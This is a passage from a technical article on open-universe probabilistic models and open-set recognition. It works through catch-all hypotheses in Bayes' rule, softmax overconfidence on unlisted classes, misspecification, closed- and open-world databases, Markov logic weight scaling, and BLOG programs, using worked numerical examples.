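# Open-universe probabilistic models and open-set recognition in machine learning

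## Why a model with a fixed list of possibilities can be confidently wrong

Open-universe probabilistic models and open-set recognition are methods in statistics and machine learning for problems where nobody can list all the objects, classes or explanations in advance. An open-universe model is a probability distribution over situations that may differ in which objects exist and which names refer to them. An open-set classifier sorts inputs into the classes of its training data and can also reject an input as belonging to none of them. Both differ from the more common design, in which the modeller fixes the list at the start and the method divides all its confidence among the entries. Stuart Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* describes uses of open-universe models in tracking aircraft by radar, working out which citations refer to the same paper, and detecting seismic events for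 the nuclear test ban treaty.

### Basic terms

A probability model assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible world, and the numbers add to 1. A possible world is one way things could be, specific enough to settle whether any statement is true. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Two tosses of a fair coin have four possible worlds with probability 0.25 each, and three of them include a head, so "at least one head" has probability 0.75.

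Bayesian inference uses such a model to learn from data. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before the data arrive, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data that did arrive. Bayes' rule connects the three:

posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of H) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over every hypothesis on the list)

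The division makes the posteriors add up to 1. It also means that each posterior depends on which other hypotheses are on the list.

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a set of labels, usually with a confidence score.

### Three poor explanations and a reserved place

Suppose an alarm goes off three nights in a row, and an engineer has three possible faults in mind, all equally probable beforehand. Fault A would set the alarm off on one night in 100, and faults B and C would each set it off on one night in 1,000, independently from night to night. The likelihood of three alarms in three nights is 10⁻⁶ under A and 10⁻⁹ under each of B and C. Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.998.

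Fault A predicts the data badly. If it were the real cause, the probability of three alarms in three nights would be one in a million. Its posterior probability is still 0.998 because it makes the data a thousand times more likely than either B or C does, and Bayes' rule compares it only with those two.

Suppose the engineer now reserves a prior of 0.01 for a fourth hypothesis, an unidentified cause that sets off the alarm on one night in ten, and leaves 0.33 for each of the others. The data have a likelihood of 10⁻³ under the reserved hypothesis, so its prior times its likelihood is 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for fault A and far less for B and C. The posterior is about 0.97 for the reserved hypothesis and about 0.03 for fault A. If all three nights had been quiet, the probability of the reserved hypothesis would have fallen from 0.01 to about 0.007, so including it has little effect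 when the listed faults explain the data well.

The figure of 0.97 rests on the assumption of one night in ten. Other assumptions, with the same prior of 0.01, give very different answers:

| Likelihood of the three alarms under the reserved hypothesis | Posterior of fault A | Posterior of the reserved hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| no reserved hypothesis | 0.998 | – |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.998 | 0.00003 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.969 | 0.029 |
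| 10⁻³ | 0.032 | 0.968 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |

Adding "something else" to a model's list of possibilities helps only if the model also specifies what data to expect when "something else" is true.

Statisticians argued over this point in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in a blog post, Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014). George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list includes every hypothesis that might explain the data, and nobody can write such a list. Leonard Savage replied that a catch-all "something else" always completes the list and usually has a very small probability, although he granted that the probability of the data under it would be vague. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody knows. He thought a hypothesis had to be definite enough to compute probabilities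 from. Dennis Lindley considered the whole issue a distraction, because every probability is conditional on something and a posterior holds on condition that nothing new turns up.

Lindley is right about the ratios, since fault A remains a thousand times as probable as fault B in every row of the table. But the odds of A against everything else range from about 500 to 1 in favour to 30,000 to 1 against, and an engineer deciding whether to replace a part needs those odds. In the same discussion, Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

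Even if "something else" is as improbable as Savage says, it may not be safe to drop. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. Under theory A, every ball carries the letter A except one, which carries a Z. Theory B is the same with the letter B, and so on through the alphabet until theory Z, under which every ball carries a Z. The priors start at 0.5 for A and halve at each step, which leaves about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for Z. If a ball is drawn and it is a Z, the probability of theory A, calculated with all 26 theories, falls from 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ (the paper prints 3 × 10⁻⁷, an arithmetic error). If the last three theories are dropped, the same draw leaves the probability of A at 0.5, even though the priors of those three total only about one in ten million.

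A theory's probability given the data is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, so an unlisted theory with a tiny prior can still be the most probable if every listed theory makes the data nearly impossible. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one may ignore implausible or unknown theories only if some listed theory gives the data a reasonably large likelihood or one is certain that no unknown theory explains the phenomenon. The engineer's original list meets neither condition.

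### The same arithmetic in a classifier

Neural-network classifiers commonly compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises the number e to each score and divides each result by their total. The confidences always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. Softmax gives the first class a confidence of 0.998 when the scores are the logarithms of the engineer's three likelihoods (−13.8, −20.7 and −20.7), and also when the scores are 6.9, 0 and 0. It is therefore impossible to tell from the confidences alone whether the top class is a good match or the least bad of three poor ones.

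Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured the consequences on photographs of birds. Their classifier's list held 100 species, and the test included 100 others. A threshold on the softmax confidence, meant to reject photographs of the unlisted species, accepted 16% of them overall but 44% of those with a confidence of 0.9 or higher. These high-confidence errors are the most likely to go unnoticed, because a screening system that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer will accept them without review.

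A stronger network does not always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues replaced an older image network with a newer one and tested both on photographs of aircraft. The system accepted and correctly named 50% of listed aircraft, up from 10%, but it also accepted 87% of high-confidence unlisted aircraft, up from 48%. Because the older network was close to useless on this task, the comparison is poor evidence of how large the effect would be between two good networks. It does show that a network can name more listed items correctly while making more confident errors on unlisted ones.

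### Misspecification

The engineer who wonders whether the fault is A, B or C is uncertain within a model. The posterior measures that uncertainty, and more data will normally shrink it. Misspecification is a different problem, which Jewson (2026) defines formally in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. A model is a family of distributions p(·; θ), one for each value of a parameter θ. It is correctly specified if the data come from p(·; θ*) for some value θ*, and misspecified if no such value exists. A posterior over θ cannot represent misspecification, because it assigns probability only to values of θ, and in a misspecified model all of them are wrong.

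More data generally will not help. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe what happens instead. After n observations the posterior of a setting θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

Here p(θ) is the prior, and d(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation between the true distribution and the predictions under θ, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data's true probability to its probability under the model. The smallest divergence the model can reach is d*. If a setting's divergence exceeds d* by only 0.01, its posterior density relative to the best setting shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations. The posterior therefore grows more certain of the best available approximation. That approximation may still give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and it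 need not even give the best predictions.

A model can become confident in one possibility even when another is equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only two settings, a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the setting closer to the observed share of heads. Further tosses can reverse which setting is favoured, and Gelman and Shalizi note that in a case of this sort the posterior may alternate between the two forever.

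Even when the central estimate is right, the reported uncertainty can be wrong. If a model fixes the standard deviation of some measurements at 1 when it is really 3, its estimate will still converge to the correct average, but its 95% intervals will contain that average only about 49% of the time, at any sample size. One family of fixes that Jewson reviews raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that the data count for less. With a power of one half, the posterior probability of fault A on the original list drops from 0.998 to 0.94, but A, B and C still receive all the probability.

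Updating a misspecified model therefore isn't enough to reveal the problem, so Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. This check can show that a model is wrong before anyone has thought of a better one. In their work on American elections, plots of this kind revealed the error in a model that treated the effect of income on voting as the same in every state. A replacement that let the effect vary showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

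*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* argues that evidence is inherently relative, so it makes little sense to weigh a hypothesis without stating what its alternative predicts. Its cautionary example is Sally Clark, whom a British court jailed in 1999 for murdering her two children. An estimate that two cot deaths in one family had a probability of 1 in 73 million may have swayed the court, but two murders might have been even less likely.

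This is surely correct as a warning about single likelihoods. A fair coin gives every sequence of twenty tosses a probability of about one in a million, so a low probability alone is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. A good check is whether the model often produces values as extreme as some observed feature of the data, such as the number of alarms. Three alarms in three nights fail that test under fault A. The failure gives the engineer a reason to look further, but not a probability for what the search will find, just as strong evidence against cot death would not by itself have established murder.

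### Four things that may be missing from the list

Software at a radar station, for example, tracks aircraft from the blips on a screen. Its list of possibilities may be incomplete in four ways, and different methods deal with each.

There may be more objects of a known type, in this case another aircraft. Open-universe models treat the number of objects as uncertain, along with everything else. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a formal language for writing these models. The identity of the objects may also be uncertain, because two radar blips on successive sweeps could come from one aircraft or two. Data association methods assign probabilities to the different ways of matching observations with objects.

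A program that recognises fifty types of aircraft may receive a picture of a fifty-first, which an open-set classifier can decline to name. Ignoring unseen classes undermines even methods that come with guarantees, such as conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse the case where labels follow a Dirichlet process, a scheme in which the next label after n examples is new with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ is a positive constant. If θ and n are both 100, the next label has a 50% chance of being new, so a set built from old labels can be right at most half the time. To fix this, they add a "joker" to the set, a label that stands for every class not yet seen.

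The blips may also come from a flock of birds, when the model contains only aircraft and random noise. The available methods for handling a kind of object missing from the model are model checking, which can reveal the misfit, and structure learning, which searches automatically for new properties and relations. In his article, Russell rates structure learning as harder than estimating parameters and reports that little was known about making it computationally feasible.

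Barnard's requirement is easier to meet in some of these cases than in others. An additional aircraft would reflect radar pulses much as the listed ones do, so the model already supplies a likelihood for its blips, and also for different ways of grouping the blips. For an unlisted class, someone has to add an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs look, and the answers will depend on that assumption as the engineer's 0.97 depended on the figure of one night in ten. The model provides no way to calculate a likelihood for the birds.

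## Deciding what to treat as closed: facts, names and objects in logic and databases

A list of facts and a list of objects can each be complete while the other is incomplete. Logicians and database researchers therefore distinguish three assumptions, each of which a designer can keep or drop separately.

The closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter described in 1978, treats a fact as false if the records neither contain nor imply it. The open-world assumption treats such a fact as unknown. Reiter thought the closed-world assumption reasonable in many cases. *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) gives the example of an airline database, where a flight that is not listed never took place. The unique names assumption holds that different names refer to different objects, and the domain closure assumption holds that only the named objects exist.

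*Unifying Logic and Probability* illustrates the difference with two facts, Father(William) = Bill and Father(Junior) = Bill. A database would give Bill exactly two children. In first-order logic, which makes none of the three assumptions, he has at least one and there is no upper limit. Suppose the records also mention a girl, Alice, but not her father. Each assumption then affects the answer in its own way:

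| Assumptions in force | Number of Bill's children |
|---|---|
| all three | exactly 2 |
| all except unique names (William may be Junior) | 1 or 2 |
| all except the closed-world assumption (Alice may be Bill's) | 2 or 3 |
| all except domain closure (Bill may have a child nobody has named) | 2 or more |
| none | 1 or more |

### Databases, logic programs and ontologies

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works as though all three assumptions held. A query that counts Bill's children counts rows and returns 2, and a query for people who are not his children returns Alice among others. Logic programming languages such as Prolog get the same result through negation as failure, in which a program accepts "Alice is not Bill's child" when it tries and fails to prove that she is. These conclusions are provisional, since a new row naming Bill as Alice's father would overturn them.

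OWL, a language for writing shared vocabularies (ontologies) for data on the web, drops all three assumptions. An OWL reasoner cannot infer that Bill has exactly two children until someone adds that William and Junior are different people and that Bill has no more than two children. If a designer instead adds the rule that nobody has more than one child, a database that enforces the rule will reject the second row as an error, but an OWL reasoner will infer that William and Junior are the same person.

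Openness also makes computation harder. An open-world conclusion has to hold in every world that fits the records, and no algorithm can decide this for every conclusion in full first-order logic. *Open-Universe Weighted Model Counting* (Belle, 2017) shows that this difficulty can be avoided with a restricted language that keeps unique names, allows infinitely many objects, and limits the rules to statements about all objects, such as "every friend of a smoker smokes".

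Suppose that everyone other than Jane smokes, that everyone is friends with everyone, and that every friend of a smoker smokes. If Jane is the only name in the program and domain closure holds, nobody else exists and Jane may be a non-smoker. If other people exist, they smoke and Jane is their friend, so she smokes too. Belle proves that a program can find all such conclusions by adding as many invented names as there are variables in the rule that has the most. With 100 names and at most two variables per rule, this raises the number of instances of a two-variable rule from 10,000 to 10,404.

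Belle's method computes probabilities by adding up the weights of possible worlds. Fast algorithms for this sum exist mainly for rules with at most two variables. The method in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) allows more variables but computes bounds instead of exact probabilities. For any fixed limit on the number of variables and the complexity of the proofs, it runs in polynomial time, even if the set of objects is unknown or infinite. However, proofs beyond the complexity limit might give tighter bounds.

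### Probabilistic databases

A probabilistic database attaches a probability to each row and, in its simplest form, treats the rows as independent. An absent row has probability zero. Systems that extract facts from web pages use such databases, but they store only the facts they rate as most probable. In NELL, one such system, 99% of the rows have a probability above 0.91. Ceylan and colleagues point out that storing everything is impossible, since a probability for every possible pair of siblings among 7 billion people would take up 196 exabytes. A fact therefore often has probability zero in these databases only because it fell below the cut-off.

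If a missing fact has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence, yet these systems add new facts all the time. The zeros also hide differences in support. In a small example database from Ceylan and colleagues, W. Smith and J. Smith appeared in the film *Ali* with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but no row lists them as a couple. The probability that they are a couple who appeared in *Ali* together is therefore zero, the same as for Thornton and Aniston, for whom the database contains none of the three facts required.

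In the open-world version, an absent row may have any probability from zero to a bound λ, so a query has a lowest and a highest possible probability. With λ = 0.3, the highest is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162 for the Smiths and 0.3³ = 0.027 for Thornton and Aniston.

Suppose that a table of people who qualify for a grant lists Ann with a probability of 0.8 and omits Ben and Cara, the only other applicants. Does anyone qualify? The closed-world answer is 0.8. In the open-world version with λ = 0.3, the lowest probability is still 0.8, when Ben and Cara both have probability zero. The highest is

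1 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.902

so the answer is the interval from 0.8 to 0.902.

This interval is easy to compute because extra facts can only make it more likely that someone qualifies. Giving every absent row a probability of zero produces the lower end, and giving each a probability of λ produces the upper end. Ceylan and colleagues prove that this works for all queries built from "and", "or" and "there is", without "not". Absent people are also interchangeable, so a program can calculate the factor 0.7 once and raise it to the power of the number of absent people. For queries that are easy in an ordinary probabilistic database, computing time grows only linearly with the number of recorded rows, as it does in the closed world.

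Negation removes this advantage. The probability that exactly one person qualifies ranges from 0.476 to 0.8, and the highest value comes from setting the absent rows to zero. In general, a program may have to search through combinations of zeros and λs, and with 50 absent rows there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Ceylan and colleagues construct a query with negation that is easy in the closed world but NP-complete in the open one, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

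### Objections to a single bound

The choice of λ needs a justification. Ceylan and colleagues suggest setting λ to the cut-off below which a system discards facts. That is sound for facts the system rated and discarded, but the cut-off places no limit on the probability of a fact that never appeared in the pages it processed.

A more serious objection is that the upper end is often too close to 1 to be useful. If the grant table omits 20 applicants instead of two, the highest probability that someone qualifies is above 0.9998. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2019) shows the same effect with 500 people and a database that lists none of them as both a scientist and a resident of Springfield. The probability that at least one scientist lives in Springfield is zero in the closed world and up to 1 − 10⁻¹⁹¹ in the open one.

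Their remedy is to cap the average probability in each table, using facts such as the share of scientists in the population. With caps of 5% for scientists and 0.5% for residents of Springfield, the upper end falls to 0.96. It is still high because the caps allow an average of 25 scientists and 2.5 residents, and it assumes the two groups overlap as much as possible. In the grant example, a cap of 1.1 on the expected number of qualifying people leaves 0.3 for Ben and Cara together. The upper end is then 0.86, reached by giving the full 0.3 to one of them. With a cap, a program has to decide which absent rows receive the permitted probability, and Friedman and Van den Broeck find that this can be hard for some queries that are easy without one.

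In *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018), Grohe and Lindner object that Ceylan and colleagues leave facts open but keep the list of objects and values closed. For example, a database of readings from unreliable temperature sensors may contain no reading between 20.2 and 20.5 °C, but such a temperature is surely still possible. Grohe and Lindner allow infinitely many objects and values, although each possible world contains only finitely many facts.

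A fixed λ no longer works here. If infinitely many independent facts each had a probability of 0.3, infinitely many of them would be true, so the probabilities must have a finite sum. If the grant table's unlisted applicants are an endless series with probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, the probability that someone qualifies is about 0.837. A program that includes only the first ten unlisted applicants calculates this probability with an error of less than 0.0002.

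One can also put a distribution on the number of objects. Braun and Möller (2020), in *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models*, note that the shortcut of raising a factor to a power works only when the number of objects is known. They propose running the calculation for each plausible number and weighting the results. If the grant table is equally likely to omit two or four applicants, the upper end is about 0.927.

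### Why Markov logic weights do not carry over

Markov logic networks, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in 2006, replace strict logical rules with weighted ones. The probability of a possible world is proportional to

exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that world. The usual version assumes domain closure. A program learns the weights from one set of objects, and they can give absurd results for a larger set.

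Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, discuss rules of the form "if x has met y, then x is sociable". Suppose this is the only rule, with weight w, and nobody knows who has met whom. If Ann is sociable, the rule holds for every y whether or not they have met, so each y contributes a factor of 2eʷ. If she is not, each y contributes eʷ + 1, because the rule fails when they have met. Each person in the population therefore multiplies the odds that Ann is sociable by 2eʷ/(1 + eʷ), which is more than 1 for any positive weight. If w is 0.083, the probability that she is sociable is 0.60 with 10 people, 0.98 with 100 and practically 1 with 1,000, although the extra people provide no information about her.

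Poole, Buchman and colleagues prove in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling* that, in a class of simple networks, a probability of this kind either does not depend on population size or approaches 0 or 1 as the population grows. Mittal and colleagues saw the practical effect in simulated data on smoking among friends. When they trained networks on groups of 20 to 100 people and tested them on groups of up to 1,000, accuracy fell sharply in the larger groups.

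It fell much less when they divided each weight by the number of cases that bear on a single fact. For Ann, that number is the population size, so a weight of 0.83 becomes 0.083 for 10 people. The probability that she is sociable stays at about 0.60 for any larger population.

The same correction can distort other predictions. Weitkämper (2025), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, considers rules such as "if there is a party, x is out". Because the party affects everyone, the correction again divides the weight by the population size, even though whether each person is out depends on only one case of the rule. With a weight of 2 and a party known to be on, the probability that a given person is out is 0.88 without the correction and 0.5005 with it in a population of 1,000. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic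 networks*, reports that no known rescaling works in general, but proves that in some simple networks the weights keep their influence without rescaling.

*Inference, Learning, and Population Size* (Jaeger and Schulte, 2018) identifies forms of model whose predictions are unaffected by adding objects, but the conditions are restrictive. Weitkämper prefers directed models, in which influence runs only one way, for example from causes to effects. With rescaled weights, their predictions for large populations still depend on the weights. Rescaling suits cases where proportions matter, such as a model trained on a random sample of the full data, but not cases where absolute numbers matter, such as a party that is fun for anyone who knows at least one sociable guest. Koponen shows that a standard type of directed model cannot express some mutual dependencies, such as each person's risk of flu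 rising with the number of others who have it.

### When to close the world

| | Close when | Leave open when |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | whoever keeps the records sees every case, as an airline does with its own flights | the facts come from partial sources, such as web pages |
| Names | someone issues exactly one identifier per object, such as an employee number | names come from free text, and matching them (record linkage) is part of the task |
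| Objects | the designer fixes the set, such as the squares of a chessboard | observations are the only sign that an object exists, as with radar blips |

A designer can make these choices separately for each table. In Belle's language, for instance, one can write that John smokes and nobody else does, which closes only the list of smokers. A hospital could reasonably close its list of surgeons, because the list would be useless for planning operations if every unlisted employee counted as a possible surgeon. It could leave its patients' allergies open, because reading a missing allergy as "no allergy" could kill a patient.

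## Writing a model in which the number of objects is unknown

A modeller who leaves the list of objects open still has to give every possible world a probability, including worlds with different numbers of objects. Milch and colleagues introduced a language for this, BLOG (short for Bayesian logic), in which a model describes the steps that could generate a world. Older modelling tools such as BUGS also generate worlds in steps, but *Unifying Logic and Probability* explains that a fixed program sets up their variables, so every world has the same ones. In BLOG, some steps add objects, and the variables that describe an object exist only in worlds that contain it.

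### A program for an urn

The usual teaching example is an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. The program below adapts an example from Li and Russell's *The BLOG Language Reference* (2014). It assumes that the urn is equally likely to hold one, two, three or four balls, and that three draws were all blue.

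```
type Ball;  type Draw;
distinct Draw D[3];
#Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 4);
random Boolean blue(Ball b) ~ BooleanDistrib(0.5);
random Ball drawn(Draw d) ~ UniformChoice({b for Ball b});
random Boolean seen(Draw d) = blue(drawn(d));
obs seen(D[0]) = true;
obs seen(D[1]) = true;
obs seen(D[2]) = true;
query size({b for Ball b});
```

The first line declares two types of object. The `distinct` line creates three named draws that exist in every world, so the set of draws is fixed. The line that starts with # is a number statement, which lets the number of balls vary between worlds. The balls have no names, so the program can refer to one only indirectly, for example as the ball drawn first.

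The three `random` lines are dependency statements, which give a distribution for each property and relation. Each ball is blue with probability one half, each draw is a random choice from the balls that exist, and the colour seen is the colour of the ball drawn. The `obs` lines supply the evidence, and the `query` line specifies the posterior to compute, which here is for the number of balls. Rearranging the lines would not change the meaning.

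BLOG also lets a modeller close a single table, such as Li and Russell's fixed list of which professor teaches which course.

### Calculating the answer by hand

BLOG builds each world from two kinds of variable. A number variable records how many objects a step creates, and a basic variable records the value of a property or relation for particular objects. In the urn program, a world with two balls has one number variable and eight basic variables (two ball colours, three choices of ball and three colours seen). A world with four balls has ten basic variables.

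The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its values, each given the values it depends on. In one possible world, there are two balls, the first blue and the second green, and all three draws pick the first. The number of balls contributes a factor of 1/4, each of the two colours 1/2, and each of the three draws 1/2, so the world's probability is 1/128. The colours seen add no further factor because the other values determine them.

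The program gives 1,274 worlds a prior probability above zero, and 289 of them contain three blue draws. Worlds with the same number of balls are equally probable, so the probability of three blue draws for each number of balls can be found by counting worlds. For example, ten of the worlds with two balls contain three blue draws. Eight are worlds where both balls are blue, since all eight possible sequences of draws are then blue. The other two are worlds where one ball is blue and is drawn all three times, since either ball can be the blue one.

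| Balls | Worlds with three blue draws | Probability of each | Total | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/128 | 0.078 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 54 | 1/864 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 224 | 1/4,096 | 0.055 | 0.17 |

The totals add up to 0.320, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. We can also use the same worlds to answer questions about identity, such as whether the first two draws picked the same ball. The probability that they did rises from 0.52 before the evidence to 0.68 after three blue draws.

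However many blue balls are drawn, the probability that the urn holds a single ball never rises above 8/15, or 0.53, because an urn with several balls, all blue, would produce the same draws. This limit depends heavily on the prior for the number of balls. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) uses a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, which sets no upper limit on that number. With that prior, the probability of a single ball would be only 0.16 even after an endless run of blue draws.

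The dependency statement for colour matters just as much. Suppose the balls came from one batch and all share a colour, which is equally likely to be blue or green. Three blue draws then have the same likelihood for every number of balls, so the posterior probability of each number stays at 0.25. The draws favour a small number of balls only because the program treats the balls' colours as independent, and a modeller could not tell from its output if this were wrong.

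In Li and Russell's version, the observer misreports the colour 20% of the time, and eight draws appear alternately blue and green. This version has 282,135,040 possible worlds. The BLOG engine estimates probabilities of 0.077, 0.275, 0.307 and 0.341 for one to four balls, while exact calculation gives 0.077, 0.269, 0.313 and 0.341. The figures differ slightly because the engine samples worlds instead of counting them all. A single ball remains possible because four of the eight reports could be mistakes.

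### Objects that come from other objects

Number statements can depend on objects that already exist. In Li and Russell's radar example, each aircraft produces a blip at each time step with probability 0.8:

`#Blip(Source=a, Time=t) ~ Bernoulli(0.8);`

Source and Time are origin functions, which link a new object to the objects that gave rise to it. Another number statement adds false alarms, which have a time but no source. BLOG requires each number statement for a given type to use a different set of origin functions, so an object's origins always identify the statement that created it.

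An aircraft that produces no blip still exists in the model. If zero, one and two aircraft are equally probable beforehand and one sweep shows no blips, their probabilities become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03, so there is still about a one in five chance that at least one is present. If objects in the model can also affect each other's motion, the tracks of visible objects can be evidence of an unseen one. Astronomers found Neptune this way, from observations of Uranus.

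*Unifying Logic and Probability* uses a model of burglar alarms to show how quickly the worlds multiply. There are one to three geological fault regions, and each contains zero to four houses. A region either has an earthquake or does not. A house is either burgled or not, and its alarm either sounds or does not, which gives four combinations per house. A region with n houses therefore has 4ⁿ combinations, and these add up to 341 as n runs from 0 to 4. The earthquake doubles this to 682 possible states of one region, so the number of worlds is

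682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374

In BLOG's formal semantics, an object's identity includes its origin. For example, the third house in region 2 is the object ⟨House, ⟨FaultRegion, ⟨Region, 2⟩⟩, 3⟩. Including the origin ensures that there is exactly one way to generate each world. Otherwise, multiplying the probabilities of the steps would not give the probability of the world.

Suppose there are two regions with one house each, burglary has a probability of 0.003, and worlds do not specify which region a house came from. A world with one burgled house and one untouched house could arise in two ways, because the burgled house could come from either region. Its probability would be the sum of two products, and with more regions there would be more products to find and add. If worlds do specify where each house came from, the two cases are different worlds, and the probability of each is a single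 product.

Objects can also generate others of their own type. Milch sketches a population in which every male-female pair has some number of offspring. Each step adds finitely many individuals, but the steps may never end, so a world can contain infinitely many.

### When a program defines exactly one distribution

Before languages of this kind, logicians attached probabilities directly to sentences, which makes it difficult to specify a complete model. For example, the statement "the probability of a burglary or an earthquake is 0.005" is compatible with infinitely many distributions, and adding more statements may leave many distributions or none. Milch and colleagues prove that a well-formed BLOG program, meaning one whose dependencies meet an acyclicity condition, specifies exactly one distribution over possible worlds, even if the number of objects has no upper limit.

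The condition excludes cycles and chains of dependencies with no beginning. In a cycle where house A's alarm copies house B's and B's copies A's, any probability of both alarms sounding fits the description. If B's alarm instead does the opposite of A's, no probability distribution fits. If each day's weather copies the previous day's and there was no first day, any probability of permanent rain fits. Milch's radar model avoids such a chain by giving each aircraft a separate starting distribution at time zero.

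No algorithm can decide for every BLOG program whether it is well-formed. The language allows recursion and infinite types such as the integers, so deciding whether a chain of dependencies ends can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Some sufficient conditions are easy to check, but a well-formed model can fail them.

Milch gives an example where a simple check for cycles would reject a valid model. A hurricane will strike two cities, A and B, in an unknown order. Damage in each city depends on its preparations, and the second city struck prepares according to the damage in the first. A diagram of all the possible influences contains a loop from A to B and back, but in any one world the hurricane strikes one city first, so influence runs only one way. With Milch's numbers, the second city suffers severe damage with probability 0.26 if the first did and 0.74 if it did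 not.

Milch's formal results cover only a version of BLOG without real numbers, although the software accepts real numbers and the radar model depends on them. Contingent Bayesian networks, which extend Bayesian networks to cases like the hurricane, are also hard to adapt to ordinary programming languages. According to *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025), the obstacles include loops of unknown length and programs that compute the labels of their own random choices.

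### Programs as models

Another family of languages starts from ordinary programming. The modeller writes a program that makes random choices, and the model is the distribution over its execution traces, each of which records all the choices made in one run. *Unifying Logic and Probability* gives the example of a program that rolls three dice. If their sum is known to be 13, 21 traces are possible, and the second die is even in 12 of them, so the probability that it is even is 4/7. Church, an influential language of this kind from 2008, extends the programming language Scheme. Because a run can create any number of objects, these languages can also express open-universe models.

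Trace-based languages differ from BLOG in the meaning of an expression such as f(1) = f(1). In BLOG, every term has one value in a given world, so the equation is always true. In a trace-based language, f(1) is a function call. If the function is random, each call makes a new choice, so the equation may be false.

In the urn example, a program that chooses a ball's colour afresh at every call makes each draw blue with probability one half, even when it picks the same ball as before. The program would run without an error message, but three blue draws would have a likelihood of 1/8 for every number of balls, so the posterior would be 0.25 for each number instead of 0.39, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.17.

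McAllester, Milch and Goodman (2008), in *Random-World Semantics and Syntactic Independence for Expressive Languages*, point out that "A and not A" can be true in such a language. If A is the toss of a fair coin and the program tosses again for each mention of A, the expression is true a quarter of the time. The usual fix is memoization, which stores the result of the first call and returns it at every later call with the same arguments. Church provides a command for this, but the modeller has to remember to use it.

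Memoization makes it harder to tell which parts of a program are independent, because procedures can compute the names under which they store random choices. Fast algorithms rely on independence to break a problem into smaller ones. McAllester and colleagues propose giving each part of a program its own branch of an infinite tree of random numbers. Each expression then keeps one value per world, and two formulas that use separate branches are guaranteed to be independent.

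There are still good reasons to prefer programs. A short recursive function can define whether repeated moves can lead from one state to another, which first-order logic cannot do. McAllester and colleagues also note that BLOG has no straightforward way to define and reuse a procedure, or to put a distribution on lists and graphs. A BLOG program is harder to misread, but a trace-based language is better when the model needs complicated data structures.

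Probabilistic logic programming avoids the problem of repeated calls in another way. In its simplest form, such a program consists of independent random facts and ordinary logical rules that derive everything else (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013, *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*). In the paper's example, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.7 and calls if she hears it, so the probability of a call is (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × 0.7 = 0.196.

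The urn fits this format too. KU Leuven's *Urn-ball Model with Poisson Prior* is a version written in the language ProbLog. Despite its title, the model makes one to four balls equally probable. Each ball is green with probability 0.1, and two draws both come up green. The posterior probability that the urn holds a single ball is 0.44, because green is rare and two green draws therefore suggest that the same ball was drawn twice.

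### Fresh names and unordered collections

Numbering objects is convenient in theory but can require a lot of computation in practice. Suppose a program divides data points into an unknown number of clusters and labels the clusters 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it deletes cluster 2, it has to renumber all the later clusters and update every data point that belongs to them.

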